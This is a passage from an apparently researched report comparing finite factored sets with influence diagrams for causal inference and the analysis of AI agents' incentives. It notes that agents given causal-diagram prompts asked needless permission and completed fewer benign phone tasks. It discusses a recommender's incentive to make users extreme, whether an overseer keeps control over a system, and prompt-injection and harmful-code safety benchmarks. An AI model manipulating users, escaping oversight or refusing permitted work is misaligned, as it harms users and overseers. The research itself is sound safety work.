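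The question still appears to be open in late 2026. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) shows that no algorithm can always determine whether another independence must hold when a distribution satisfies the independences of two causal graphs at once. This result on a related problem gives some reason for caution, but it does not settle Garrabrant's problem, because structural independence obeys rules, such as composition, that ordinary independence does not.

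Even if the problem is decidable, solving it might take too long in practice. Three observed bits have eight possible combinations and therefore 4,140 variables, so a complete database would contain about 71 billion triples. The proof for the three logs used six triples. Garrabrant hoped that understanding the problem better would make inference fast, but there seems to be no efficient general algorithm yet.

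Restricted problems are easier. For one of them, Inazumi and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of observations times the square of the number of variables. But the algorithm needs more observations than there are possible combinations of values, which is over a million for 20 binary variables.

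## Whether coming earlier means being a cause

When X comes before Y in structural time, Y depends on every factor that X depends on, plus at least one more. People who infer this order from data usually also want to know whether changing X would change Y. In the discussion under Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk introducing the theory, a commenter called cousin_it argued that knowing the order isn't enough to tell.

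The objection uses ten envelopes, each with a number inside. Alice ends up knowing three of the numbers and Bob ends up knowing all ten, but this can happen in three ways:

1. Alice looks in three envelopes, and Bob separately looks in all ten.
2. Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw, and Bob looks in the other seven.
3. Bob looks in all ten envelopes and tells Alice three of the numbers.

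If the ten numbers are the factors and nobody makes mistakes, the history of Alice's knowledge contains three factors and the history of Bob's contains all ten, so her knowledge comes strictly before his in all three stories. But tricking Alice about what she saw would mislead Bob only in the second story, and in the third the influence runs from Bob to Alice. To cousin_it, coming before looked more like depending on fewer basic facts than like causing.

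Paul Christiano agreed that "causal" was not quite the right word. He also pointed out that the example depends on perfect perception. If Alice can misread a number, what she perceives can differ from what the envelopes contain, and her errors add factors to her history. The table shows the case where each reading or report can go wrong independently.

| How they learn the numbers | Order without errors | Order with errors |
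|---|---|---|
| Separately | Alice before Bob | neither comes first |
| Alice tells Bob | Alice before Bob | Alice before Bob |
| Bob tells Alice | Alice before Bob | neither comes first |

The first two rows now match the causal story. In the third, Bob does not come first, because he told Alice about only three envelopes and his errors in reading the other seven never reach her. What he saw in those three does come strictly before what she knows. So errors restore the causal order here, provided we pick variables of the right size.

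### How much Garrabrant concedes

A second case from cousin_it is harder to explain away. Alice reads the numbers in three envelopes and tells them to Bob, who reads seven more. She also reads the number in a special envelope, which she never mentions. Her knowledge doesn't come before Bob's, because its history contains the special envelope. If she later forgets that number, her knowledge does come before his. Her report to Bob hasn't changed, yet by forgetting she seems to have travelled back in time and become a cause of his knowledge.

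Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of why he calls the ordering "time" rather than "causality". In his view, Alice's knowledge after forgetting is a new, coarser variable, so it can have a different place in the order. He accepted that structural time then disagrees with ordinary physical time.

A small machine that Garrabrant described in the same exchange shows how far the two can differ. It has two cells, each holding a bit. At every step the first cell stays the same and the second becomes the XOR of the two. Suppose the starting bits are independent and neither is a fair coin flip. After one step the cells are dependent, so Garrabrant argued that independence marks out the starting state. But after two steps the second cell returns to its original value. Its value at step two is therefore the same variable as its value at step zero, so it comes strictly before its value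 at step one.

The commenter had earlier asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before" if it need not match time, causality or what one can compute from what. Garrabrant replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," but he offered some partial answers. One was that if X is before Y, whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X, which links time to independence. Another was that someone reasoning about the situation is more likely to know X without Y than Y without X, since a process that learns Y tends to pick up enough to determine X.

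A third answer is causal, but holds only under certain conditions. Suppose that some causal graph without deterministic nodes fits the data, that X and Y are both nodes in it, and that the distribution has no coincidental independences, even among derived variables. Then, if X comes before Y, the graph has a directed path from X to Y. This follows from the translation of graphs into factored spaces, which turns ancestors into earlier variables.

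The envelopes don't meet the conditions, because without errors Alice's knowledge is an exact function of Bob's. The two message logs might not meet them either. If both logs are copies of an original message, the first perfect and the second with errors, the first log still comes before the second in structural time. But altering an entry in the first log wouldn't change the second. The inference from two bits therefore supports a causal conclusion only if we can rule out a perfect copy, which we can't do from the logs alone.

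### Whether an exact copy is a separate variable

Garrabrant's main disagreement with Pearl, as he sees it, centres on perfect copies of variables. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he says that there is nothing real about a variable beyond its information content. If X′ is an exact copy of X, he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Y responds to X or to X′. In Pearl's models, the arrows specify which variable responds to which, so the question always has an answer.

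Suppose a display by a road shows whether the river is high, and a siren warns the town of floods. The river (X) is high on 10 per cent of days and the display (X′) is never wrong. The siren (Y) sounds on 90 per cent of the days when the river is high and on no others. An engineer may have connected the siren to a float in the river or to the display:

- river → display and river → siren
- river → display → siren

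Both graphs fit the records perfectly. But if a vandal made the display show "high" every day, the siren would still sound on 9 per cent of days with the first wiring, and on 90 per cent with the second.

A factored set can't represent this difference if the display is correct in every world. The river and the display then divide the worlds in the same way, so they are one variable with one history.

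The best argument for Pearl's side is that the wiring is a fact about the town whether or not anyone can infer it from the records. Someone who has opened the siren's casing knows which graph is right, and anyone who wants to prevent false alarms needs to know too. Pearl has long held that observation alone isn't enough to answer questions about interventions, so on his view a graph *should* contain more than a distribution does. A modeller uses the arrows to record causal judgements that come from outside the distribution. Garrabrant acknowledges that structural equations contain this extra structure and says that he leaves it out on purpose.

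His position looks stronger with a different pair of copies. If we drew the river's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit as separate nodes, we would have to decide which one makes the river freeze. No experiment could settle that, because there is no right answer. The same difficulty arises when one variable is a coarser version of another. On AXRP, Garrabrant gives the example of a diagram with one node for an agent and another for a simplified description of the same agent. The arrow to the agent's effects has to come from one of the two, and it isn't clear which.

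The two examples differ in whether the copies could ever disagree. A display can be wrong, whereas a Fahrenheit temperature always matches the Celsius one. Christiano made the general point using Alice: if her perception is perfect in every possible world, no one can intervene on it without changing the envelopes, so it matters a lot whether we consider only possible worlds. He thought we mostly should, because a theory of decisions shouldn't depend on what happens in obviously impossible worlds. Someone who wants to consider such worlds can start from a more naive state of knowledge in which they are still possible. Garrabrant endorsed this, at least tentatively, and said it pointed to the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's.

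To apply this to the siren, we add the vandal as a factor, so the display's history contains the river and the vandal. The siren's history contains the vandal only if the siren gets its signal from the display, in which case the display comes strictly before the siren. With the other wiring, neither comes first. A factored set can therefore represent both wirings after all, as long as it includes worlds in which the display is wrong, even if no vandal has ever touched the display.

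This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. Someone still has to think of the vandal and specify whether the siren would respond to a false display, because neither is in the records. Pearl's modeller makes these same judgements when drawing the arrow, while a modeller using a factored set makes them when choosing the worlds and functions.

### Influence diagrams with the same distribution

The distinction matters for alignment because incentives depend on it. An appendix to the paper by Everitt and colleagues compares pairs of influence diagrams that have the same joint distribution under every policy but permit different incentives. The diagrams in the first pair differ only in whether an arrow runs from a variable X to the agent's utility.

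In the content recommender example, polarising posts again make a moderate user extreme and neutral posts change nothing, so the posts fully determine the user's opinion after reading. Neutral posts get clicks 30 per cent of the time and polarising posts 60 per cent. One diagram has arrows into clicks from both posts and opinion, while the other has an arrow into clicks only from posts. However often the system chooses polarising posts, both diagrams give the same probabilities for posts, opinion and clicks.

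The two diagrams give different click rates for a case that never arises, in which a user sees polarising posts and stays moderate. In the first diagram, the rate would be 20 per cent, so the system has the instrumental control incentive on opinion described earlier. In the second, it would still be 60 per cent, so the system has no such incentive. The value of control can also differ. If extreme users clicked on 70 per cent of neutral posts, a system that could set opinions directly could raise its click rate from 60 to 70 per cent in the first diagram but would gain nothing in the second.

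A factored set for the same situation can have three factors: which posts the system shows, whether the user would click on a neutral post, and whether the user would click on a polarising one. Posts and opinion are then the same variable, and their history is the first factor. The history of clicks contains all three factors. Both diagrams lead to these histories, so the factored set doesn't distinguish between the diagrams. It also can't express the instrumental control incentive, because none of its worlds combines polarising posts with a moderate user.

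The 2024 translation does distinguish the two diagrams, because it doesn't fix the functions. Opinion gets two factors of its own, one for each kind of post. Clicks get four factors in the first diagram, one for each combination of posts and opinion, and only two in the second. Opinion therefore comes strictly before clicks in the first space but not in the second. However, this difference comes from the arrow the modeller drew, and the data couldn't reveal it. The data also aren't generic in either space, because they give probability zero to every world in which opinion doesn't follow posts.

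For this purpose the causal diagram is the better starting point. A world in which a moderate user looks at polarising posts is possible. Designers could measure how people react to a single polarising post before it changes their views, and the proposal to reward predicted clicks relies on such measurements. Garrabrant could accept this and add the missing worlds to the factored set. But a designer who built the set from the system's logs would have no reason to add them, and so would miss the incentive.

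The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of an arrow between two variables. Suppose an overseer's instruction always matches the entry on a task list, and a system reads the list and earns a reward of 1 for doing the listed task. In one diagram, a clerk copies the instruction onto the list. In the other, the overseer reads the instruction aloud from the existing list. The probabilities are the same, but the system has a response incentive on the instruction only in the first diagram. In the second, a different instruction wouldn't change the list or what the system does, so the overseer isn't in control.

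With exact copying, a factored set treats the instruction, the entry and the system's best action as a single variable, so it can't represent which one controls which. Occasional copying mistakes would help. If the clerk miscopied both kinds of instruction at the same rate, and one kind was more common than the other, the argument for two bits would put the instruction before the entry.

Everitt and colleagues use these pairs to argue against a weaker notion of cause from decision analysis. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) defines cause and effect in terms of decisions, and lets causal claims vary with the decisions available. By this standard, both diagrams in each pair count as causal, because every variable that responds to the decision is a descendant of it. This is enough for choosing the best posts, since both recommender diagrams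 predict the same clicks for each choice, but a designer who wants to know why the system prefers those posts, or what it would do if somebody else changed the instruction, needs a stronger notion.

This somewhat resembles Garrabrant's position. If causal claims can vary with the available decisions, then whether the display causes the siren to sound might depend on whether anyone can alter the display. For Garrabrant, it depends on whether the display is wrong in any world in the set.

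### Changing a variable by swapping factors

Factored sets have their own way of describing a hypothetical change. Given two worlds s and t and a set of factors C, the chimera function used to define histories builds a third world, χ_C(s, t), which matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. Garrabrant interprets this as surgery on t that sets the factors in C to their values in s and leaves the rest of the world alone. In the AXRP interview, he suggests that one can view a factored set as a theory of intervention.

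The swap differs from Pearl's do-operator. In the envelope example, intervening on Alice's knowledge gives her a false belief but leaves the numbers in the envelopes unchanged, so Bob's knowledge changes only if he relies on her report. But without errors, the only factors in Alice's history are the numbers themselves, so a swap that changes her knowledge must also change those numbers. It therefore changes Bob's knowledge in all three stories.

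A swap also gives a definite result only for some variables. Suppose two coins both land tails, and we want to change the number of heads to one. We could turn over either coin, and the number of heads doesn't determine which. Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value fixes every factor in its history:

X = ⋁H(X),

where ⋁H(X) is the variable that records the values of all the factors in H(X). The result of the first toss is counterfactable, because its history contains only that toss. The number of heads is not, because its history contains both tosses and a total of one leaves both undetermined.

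The example of rain and a wet pavement shows how this relates to the do-operator. Its three factors are whether it rains (probability 0.4), whether the pavement gets wet if it rains (0.9), and whether it gets wet if it doesn't (0.2). Rain is counterfactable because it is a factor, but wetness is not counterfactable, since we could make a dry pavement wet either by making it rain or by changing what happens when it doesn't.

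Pearl's do(wet) picks one of these options. It leaves the rain alone and makes the pavement wet regardless, which amounts to setting both of the pavement's own factors to "yes". Those two factors taken together are counterfactable, so the swap is well defined. Rain keeps its probability of 0.4, because the factors are independent. It also has this probability among the worlds where both of the pavement's factors are already "yes":

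0.072 / (0.072 + 0.108) = 0.4.

Among all worlds with a wet pavement, the probability of rain is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. So in a factored space, an intervention has the same effect on the probability of rain as conditioning on an event more detailed than "the pavement is wet".

But to find that event, we need to know which factors belong to the pavement. A factored set alone doesn't group its factors by node, so we have to take that information from the graph. If we had drawn the arrow from the pavement to the rain instead, wetness would be a factor, do(wet) would set that factor alone, and the probability of rain would rise to 0.75.

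Few variables in real situations are likely to be counterfactable, since most events have long histories that their outcomes don't reveal. Garrabrant therefore adds a weaker condition, under which X is counterfactable *relative to* W if ⋁H(X) is structurally independent of W given X. This means that once we know X, the further details of its history make no difference to W, so it doesn't matter which of them we change. The average in the statistics office is counterfactable relative to the published figure if the office weights both answers equally, but not if it weights them differently.

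Suppose that whether a pedestrian slips depends only on chance and how wet the pavement is, and that whether people carry umbrellas depends on rain. Wetness is counterfactable relative to slipping but not relative to umbrellas. We can therefore say how many more people would slip if the pavement were wet, but to say how many more would carry umbrellas, we would also have to specify how it got wet. Garrabrant thinks some counterfactuals seem clear and others ill-defined because the variable we want to change is not always detailed enough to determine all the effects of the change.

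That is a plausible account of everyday speech, where "if the pavement were wet" could mean that it had rained or that someone had spilled a bucket of water. Pearl's rule removes the ambiguity by keeping everything upstream of the pavement fixed, so the number of umbrellas stays the same. But the answer depends on the direction of the arrow. If the arrow were reversed, the same data would imply that wetting the pavement brings out more umbrellas.

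## What each formalism has been used for

Influence diagrams have so far led to more results than factored sets have. They were used to develop the incentive criteria and the experiments for finding agents. Richens and Everitt (2024) also used them, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, to prove that an agent that decides well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

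### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough for this kind of adaptation, since anyone with the graph and its probability tables can work out the best decision after an intervention. They did not know whether a causal model was necessary. Large neural networks adapt to many new situations although nobody builds causal reasoning into them, so it might have been possible to adapt without one.

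The theorem concerns an influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or swapping "yes" and "no". The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. The main assumptions are:

- The agent decides well under every local intervention on every variable, including variables it can't observe, and under every lottery over such interventions.
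- Its decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment.
- The variables include all common causes.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a café decides each morning whether to put tables outside. Tables earn 2 if the street is busy and lose 1 if it is quiet, and leaving them inside earns 0. We want to know whether closing the road to cars makes the street busier. The council announces a lottery: with probability q it will close the road, and otherwise it will keep pedestrians away. If p is the probability of a busy street after a closure, putting tables out earns on average

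q(3p − 1) − (1 − q) = 3pq − 1.

The café should therefore put them out when q is above 1/(3p). If it switches at q = 5/12, then p = 0.8. In a second lottery, the council keeps the road open instead of closing it. If the café now switches at q = 2/3, the street is busy with probability 0.5 when the road is open. Closing the road therefore makes the street busier, so the arrow runs from road to street. In a third lottery, the council leaves the road alone. A switch at q = 0.595 would mean that the street is normally busy 56 per cent of the time, so the road is closed on 20 per cent of days.

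The general proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time. It requires knowing the utility function and the list of variables in advance. It also fails for a few finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average. As in Meek's theorem, these environments have zero volume.

We can infer less from imperfect agents. If the café's average earnings may fall short of the best possible by up to 0.1, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.375 and q = 0.458 in the first lottery, and we could only place p between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall for small shortfalls, and we may miss weak arrows.

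A system that sees only the joint distribution of two variables usually can't tell which causes the other. The theorem implies that such a system can't be sure of adapting to every change in those variables, however much data it has. Similarly, a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another to keep making good decisions there without trial and error.

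The premise is very strong, however, because no real system decides well under every lottery over every local intervention. An agent that did would already be answering many causal questions through its choices. Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to have learned part of the causal model, but they leave the details to future work.

The second assumption also excludes the cases that matter most for incentives. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through some variable to the utility, so the theorem doesn't cover a recommender that gains clicks by changing opinions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment.

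If, as such theorems suggest, a capable agent must contain a causal model, designers might extract that model instead of drawing a diagram themselves. They would still have to supply the variables and the utility function, which are often the hard part.

### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The theorem uses Markov processes, not influence diagrams. In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities.

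The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a green button and the door then opens on at most k of the next n pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens on more than k. A robot that maximises its chance of success presses the button that goes with the more likely outcome. With ten pushes, it switches from red to green at k = 7, which implies that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, it switches at k = 70, and the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.70.

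For a transition with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is now the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Even an agent that only manages half the best possible chance (δ = 0.5) on goals of 101 steps therefore determines the door's probability to within 0.09.

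The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices give no information about them. They also tested a simpler version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

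The original theorem requires an agent that sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

A world model of this kind may leave out causal direction. If the state records whether the road is closed and whether the street is busy, the transition probabilities give the chance of each combination tomorrow. These probabilities are usually equally consistent with an arrow from road to street and one from street to road. An agent can therefore achieve any goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which arrow is right, and Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

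The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. People might be able to extract such models from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe, but this would need methods that work at a much larger scale.

### Influence diagrams in prompts

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, put influence diagrams to a more practical use. They had language model agents draw a diagram of their own task and consult it before acting. The method has three steps:

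1. The model builds the diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, and a program checks it for errors such as cycles.
2. The diagram goes into the prompt as text. The model has to find its current position in the diagram and think through the likely consequences of its next action.
3. After each action, the model can revise the diagram.

When someone asks an agent to run a piece of code, the decision is whether to run or reject it, and the utilities are helpfulness and safety. The nature of the code affects both utilities.

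Hahm and colleagues compared this method with a basic prompt and an existing safety prompt on three benchmarks. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases in which an agent is asked to run or write harmful code. The table gives the percentage of cases the agent refused and the percentage in which the harmful code had its intended effect.

| Model | Refused: basic | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Harm done: basic | Harm done: safety prompt | Harm done: diagram |
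|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 31 | 47 | 70 | 54 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 26 | 48 | 73 | 46 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 42 | 51 | 64 | 43 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 22 | 35 | 73 | 60 | 52 |

The second benchmark, MobileSafetyBench, has agents operate an emulated phone. The researchers set aside 10 of its 45 high-risk tasks for a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. On the other 35, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86 per cent with the diagram, and GPT-4o refused about three times as often as with the baseline prompt. On the 35 low-risk tasks, successful completions by GPT-4o and Claude fell by up to 14 per cent, mainly because they asked for permission before reading the user's text messages. On AgentHarm, which has 176 openly harmful requests, the gain over the safety prompt was smaller.

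These are clear improvements, although all four models are now old and the harmful code still worked in a third to a half of cases. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the theory of influence diagrams, since the agents never apply its graphical criteria for incentives. The diagram may help because its arrows are correct, or because drawing it makes the model spend longer on what could go wrong. A comparison with ordinary safety prompts can't distinguish between these explanations.

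### Economic models and installed incentives

Influence diagrams have also spread to economics. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models to let the options available at a decision depend on earlier variables, so that a consumer can't spend more than they have. It also allows inputs with no specified distribution, so modellers can plug one model into another.

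The first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Whatever the consumer doesn't spend in the first period earns interest and is available in the second. Savings are the only link between the periods, so one can split the diagram there, solve the second period for each level of savings, and then use the answers to solve the first. With ten periods and 100 possible levels of spending in each, there are 10²⁰ spending plans, but working backwards through 100 levels of savings takes only about 100,000 comparisons. Economists have long solved such problems backwards, and the new framework lets them see from the diagram where a model can be split.

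A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and lets the rate at which the agent discounts the future vary. It can also include the agent's memory, so that remembering can carry a penalty and the agent can choose what to remember. The usual models of decisions under partial information instead assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally from everything it has seen. Benthall and Lujan's definitions so far cover only one agent. They have begun a software library, scikit-agent.

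Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, objects that incentive analysis with influence diagrams only identifies the incentives an agent already has, without changing them. Su proposes giving long-lived AI assistants incentives while they run, by making their computing budget, memory and permissions depend on how well they have done on tasks that someone has checked.

In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, wording the prompt in terms of incentives had no detectable effect. A policy that gave more resources to some tasks raised success on the hardest kind from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. This is useful for anyone running such an assistant, but it doesn't show that the models respond to incentives, since more computing power may help them either way. Su's evidence on long-term incentives comes from simulations, in which the programmer specifies how the agent responds.

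The objection that a diagram changes nothing by itself is accurate but not very damaging. When Everitt and colleagues redesigned the recommender to maximise predicted clicks, they used the diagram to decide which arrow to remove, and removing it changed the incentive.

### What followed the 2021 paper on factored sets

When Garrabrant presented factored sets in 2021, he told people who knew his work that he found them "about as exciting as Logical Induction". That was an earlier theory he had developed with several co-authors for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Since 2021, other researchers have mostly explained factored sets or extended their mathematics.

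The explanations began within weeks, with the AXRP interview and Shah's newsletter. Forum posts about Garrabrant's theory continued until at least July 2025, and several were questions about how to connect it to existing work. In 2022, Chris van Merwijk, who had worked on the value of information criterion, asked what in the theory corresponds to the do-operator. In 2023, David Reber asked about using factored sets in causal representation learning, which tries to find the variables of a causal model in raw data such as images.

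Mayer made the main mathematical extensions, beginning with a bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*. The forum post *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* summarises it. The thesis replaces partitions and factorizations with functions and products of sets, much as the 2024 paper later did. It also proves that inference is decidable, which answers a question Garrabrant left open in 2021.

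A decidable inference problem can still be slow to solve. In a forum comment, Mayer said that efficient inference would probably be the next project, and that the work on infinite factored spaces was a way to handle real-valued data. Of the two, only the work on infinite spaces seems to have appeared so far.

There seems to be no published application of factored sets to a real dataset or a trained AI system. One forum reader wrote that they had thought about factored sets a good amount over a year or two, but kept going back to Pearl-style influence diagrams and weren't sure why. They suspected it was partly because the presentation relied on combinatorics, which they disliked, and they wished more of it were translated into graphs.

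This is only one reader's view, and the 2024 translation from graphs partly provides what they wanted. But presentation is probably not the only problem. Someone analysing a recommender can draw an influence diagram and read off its incentives in a few minutes. Factored sets offer nothing as quick, and inferring order from two variables requires exact independences that real data rarely have. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because factored sets are decades younger than influence diagrams and far fewer people have worked on them.

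### Whether neural networks factor the world

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, split the world into independent parts. Despite the similar terminology, they do not use Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets. By "orthogonal" they mean that two parts of a network's representation lie in perpendicular directions, whereas Garrabrant uses the word for variables with disjoint histories.

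Researchers generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They replaced each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations with a single number and trained a transformer to predict the next number. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes.

To predict well, the network has to track what the past reveals about each of the five processes. This takes two numbers per process, because each has three possibilities and two of their probabilities determine the third. Tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both methods work equally well if the processes are independent given the observed symbols.

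The transformer tracked the processes separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its internal activity, close to the 10 predicted for separate tracking and far from the 135 predicted for joint tracking. The directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular. A larger network, with ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. A chain of processes in which each depended on the ones before it also gave similar results, because the processes were still independent given the symbols.

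In a further test, the researchers replaced some symbols with random ones. The network can't distinguish these from genuine symbols, and each random symbol gives misleading evidence about all five processes, so tracking the processes separately now loses information. At every noise level, the networks still used about ten dimensions early in training. With heavier noise, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost information.

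Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. The abstract of the later conference version of *Transformers learn factored representations* is more cautious and mentions only the gradual expansion. A simpler explanation for the early stage might be that networks learn the easiest part of a pattern first.

The experiments give reason to hope that a trained network can be described in terms of independent parts, including with factored sets. But the researchers built the five processes themselves, so they knew what to look for. They note that finding such parts without this knowledge will require new tools. Computing histories in a real language model would require those tools too.

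## Which results carry over between influence diagrams and factored sets

Only brief published remarks connect influence diagrams with factored sets. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper that a theory of causality across levels of abstraction may help us understand agents as systems whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences, and they cite papers by Everitt, Kenton and their co-authors. Kenton and colleagues write that their definition of an agent closely matches one from Garrabrant's 2021 forum post *Saving Time*, which describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past. Neither paper translates one framework into the other, so the derivations below are this report's own, based on the published definitions, except where a source is named.

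### A small diagram as a factored space

S is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An agent sees the weather and decides whether to take an umbrella (D=1) or not (D=0). The utility U is 1 if D equals S and 0 otherwise. The diagram has arrows from S to D, from S to U, and from D to U.

The 2024 translation gives each node one factor for every setting of its parents. S has no parents, so it gets one factor. D gets two factors, D₀ for what the agent does when it is dry and D₁ for what it does when it rains, which together form the agent's policy table. U would get four factors, but we can leave them out because we know its function. The three remaining factors have two values each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, one for each combination of a policy and the weather.

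| Policy | D₀ | D₁ | U if dry | U if rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the weather | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never take the umbrella | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always take it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A product distribution on these worlds consists of a probability of rain and a policy, which may be randomised. If it rains with probability 0.3, the expected utility is

0.7 × P(D₀=0) + 0.3 × P(D₁=1),

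and the agent gets the maximum of 1 by matching the weather.

The history of S contains only S, while the histories of D and U both contain S, D₀ and D₁. The weather therefore comes strictly before the decision, as in the diagram. But the decision doesn't come strictly before the utility, even though the diagram has an arrow from the decision to the utility, because the two have the same history. If we left the utility's function open, its four factors would join the utility's history and restore the order, but the model would then have 128 worlds. We therefore need the version with open functions to carry over a criterion about directed paths.

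The policy table is made up of whole factors, so it is counterfactable, meaning that swapping it for another table has a definite result. The decision isn't counterfactable, because if it is dry and the agent's policy is to match the weather, we could get D=1 either by making it rain or by changing D₀.

### Results about nodes

The translation preserves d-separation and ancestry among nodes, so all four incentive criteria have exact counterparts in factored sets. The table assumes open functions, a single decision and, for simplicity, a single utility downstream of that decision. The "reduced space" is the translation of the diagram's minimal reduction, which omits links from observations that can't help the agent.

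| What the diagram permits | Equivalent condition in the factored space |
|---|---|
| Value of information for X | X and U are structurally dependent given D and its other observations |
| Response incentive on X | X comes strictly before D in the reduced space |
| Value of control for X | X comes no later than U in the reduced space |
| Instrumental control incentive on X | D comes strictly before X, and X no later than U |

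Soundness and completeness also carry over, because the theorems differ only in terminology. But they concern what a diagram permits, and the two frameworks can still lead to different conclusions about a particular model.

In the grade predictor example, suppose a lottery assigns applicants to schools with the same odds for every race, but the modeller has kept the arrow from race to school. In a structural causal model, the school can depend on a single lottery draw, whatever the applicant's race. Changing an applicant's race would then change neither their school nor their predicted grade, so there is no response incentive on race.

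For each race, the translated space has a separate factor for the school an applicant would attend if they belonged to that race. Those factors are independent, so with two schools and even odds, changing an applicant's race changes their school half the time. If school matters to the best prediction, every optimal predictor now responds to race and counts as counterfactually unfair. This difference comes entirely from the extra independence that the translation assumes, so it doesn't show that a predictor is unfair. Giving each node a single noise variable, as in Christiano's version of factored sets, avoids the problem.

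Value of information and value of control don't have this problem, since they compare only expected utilities. Instrumental control incentives can have it in larger diagrams, when the decision affects both X and the utility through the same variable.

### Value of information for an average

A factored space also contains variables that are not nodes, and one can try to apply the same conditions to them. For value of information, the candidate criterion is that a derived variable X can be worth knowing exactly when it is structurally dependent on the utility given the decision and the agent's other observations.

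Suppose an operator looks after two water tanks, each independently full (1) or empty (0), and M is their average level. The operator decides whether to run a pump, and gets utility 1 for running it when at least one tank is empty or leaving it off when both are full, and 0 otherwise. If each tank is full with probability 0.7, both are full with probability 0.49. An operator who sees nothing should run the pump, and will be right with probability 0.51. An operator who sees M will always be right, so M is worth 0.49. M also meets the criterion for being potentially valuable, because both tanks are in the history of M and in the history of the utility.

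If the operator already sees both tank levels, M adds no information. M's history given the two levels is empty, so the criterion correctly excludes M. D-separation would also exclude it, but ordinary d-separation would not.

The candidate is sound for any X that the decision doesn't affect. Suppose X is structurally independent of the utility given the decision and the observations, and consider a policy that gives every action positive probability. By the fundamental theorem, the expected utility given observations o and action d is the same at every value of X. Since the policy's factors are independent of the rest of the world, this is also the agent's expected utility from choosing d after seeing o. The best action is therefore the same whether or not the agent knows X.

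Completeness fails if the utility's function is fixed. Suppose the operator instead earns 1 for running the pump, plus a bonus equal to M. M and the earnings are structurally dependent given the decision, but running the pump is always better, whatever the tanks' probabilities, so M is never worth knowing. Everitt and colleagues note that, for the same reason, completeness for value of information doesn't follow from the completeness of d-separation. They point out that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen's attempted proof from 1999 left out the step from dependence to value.

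We can recover completeness in one simple case. Let the utility be 0 or 1, with the decision as a parent and its probability table left open. Suppose X, computed from variables the decision doesn't affect, is structurally dependent on the utility given the decision and the observations. By the fundamental theorem, there are probabilities for which some action d, after some observations o, has an overall chance c of yielding utility 1, but a higher chance at one value of X and a lower chance at another. We then change the table so that every other action yields utility 1 with probability c. Without X, the agent's chance after o is c whatever it does. With X, it can choose d when X raises d's chance above c and another action otherwise, so X has positive value.

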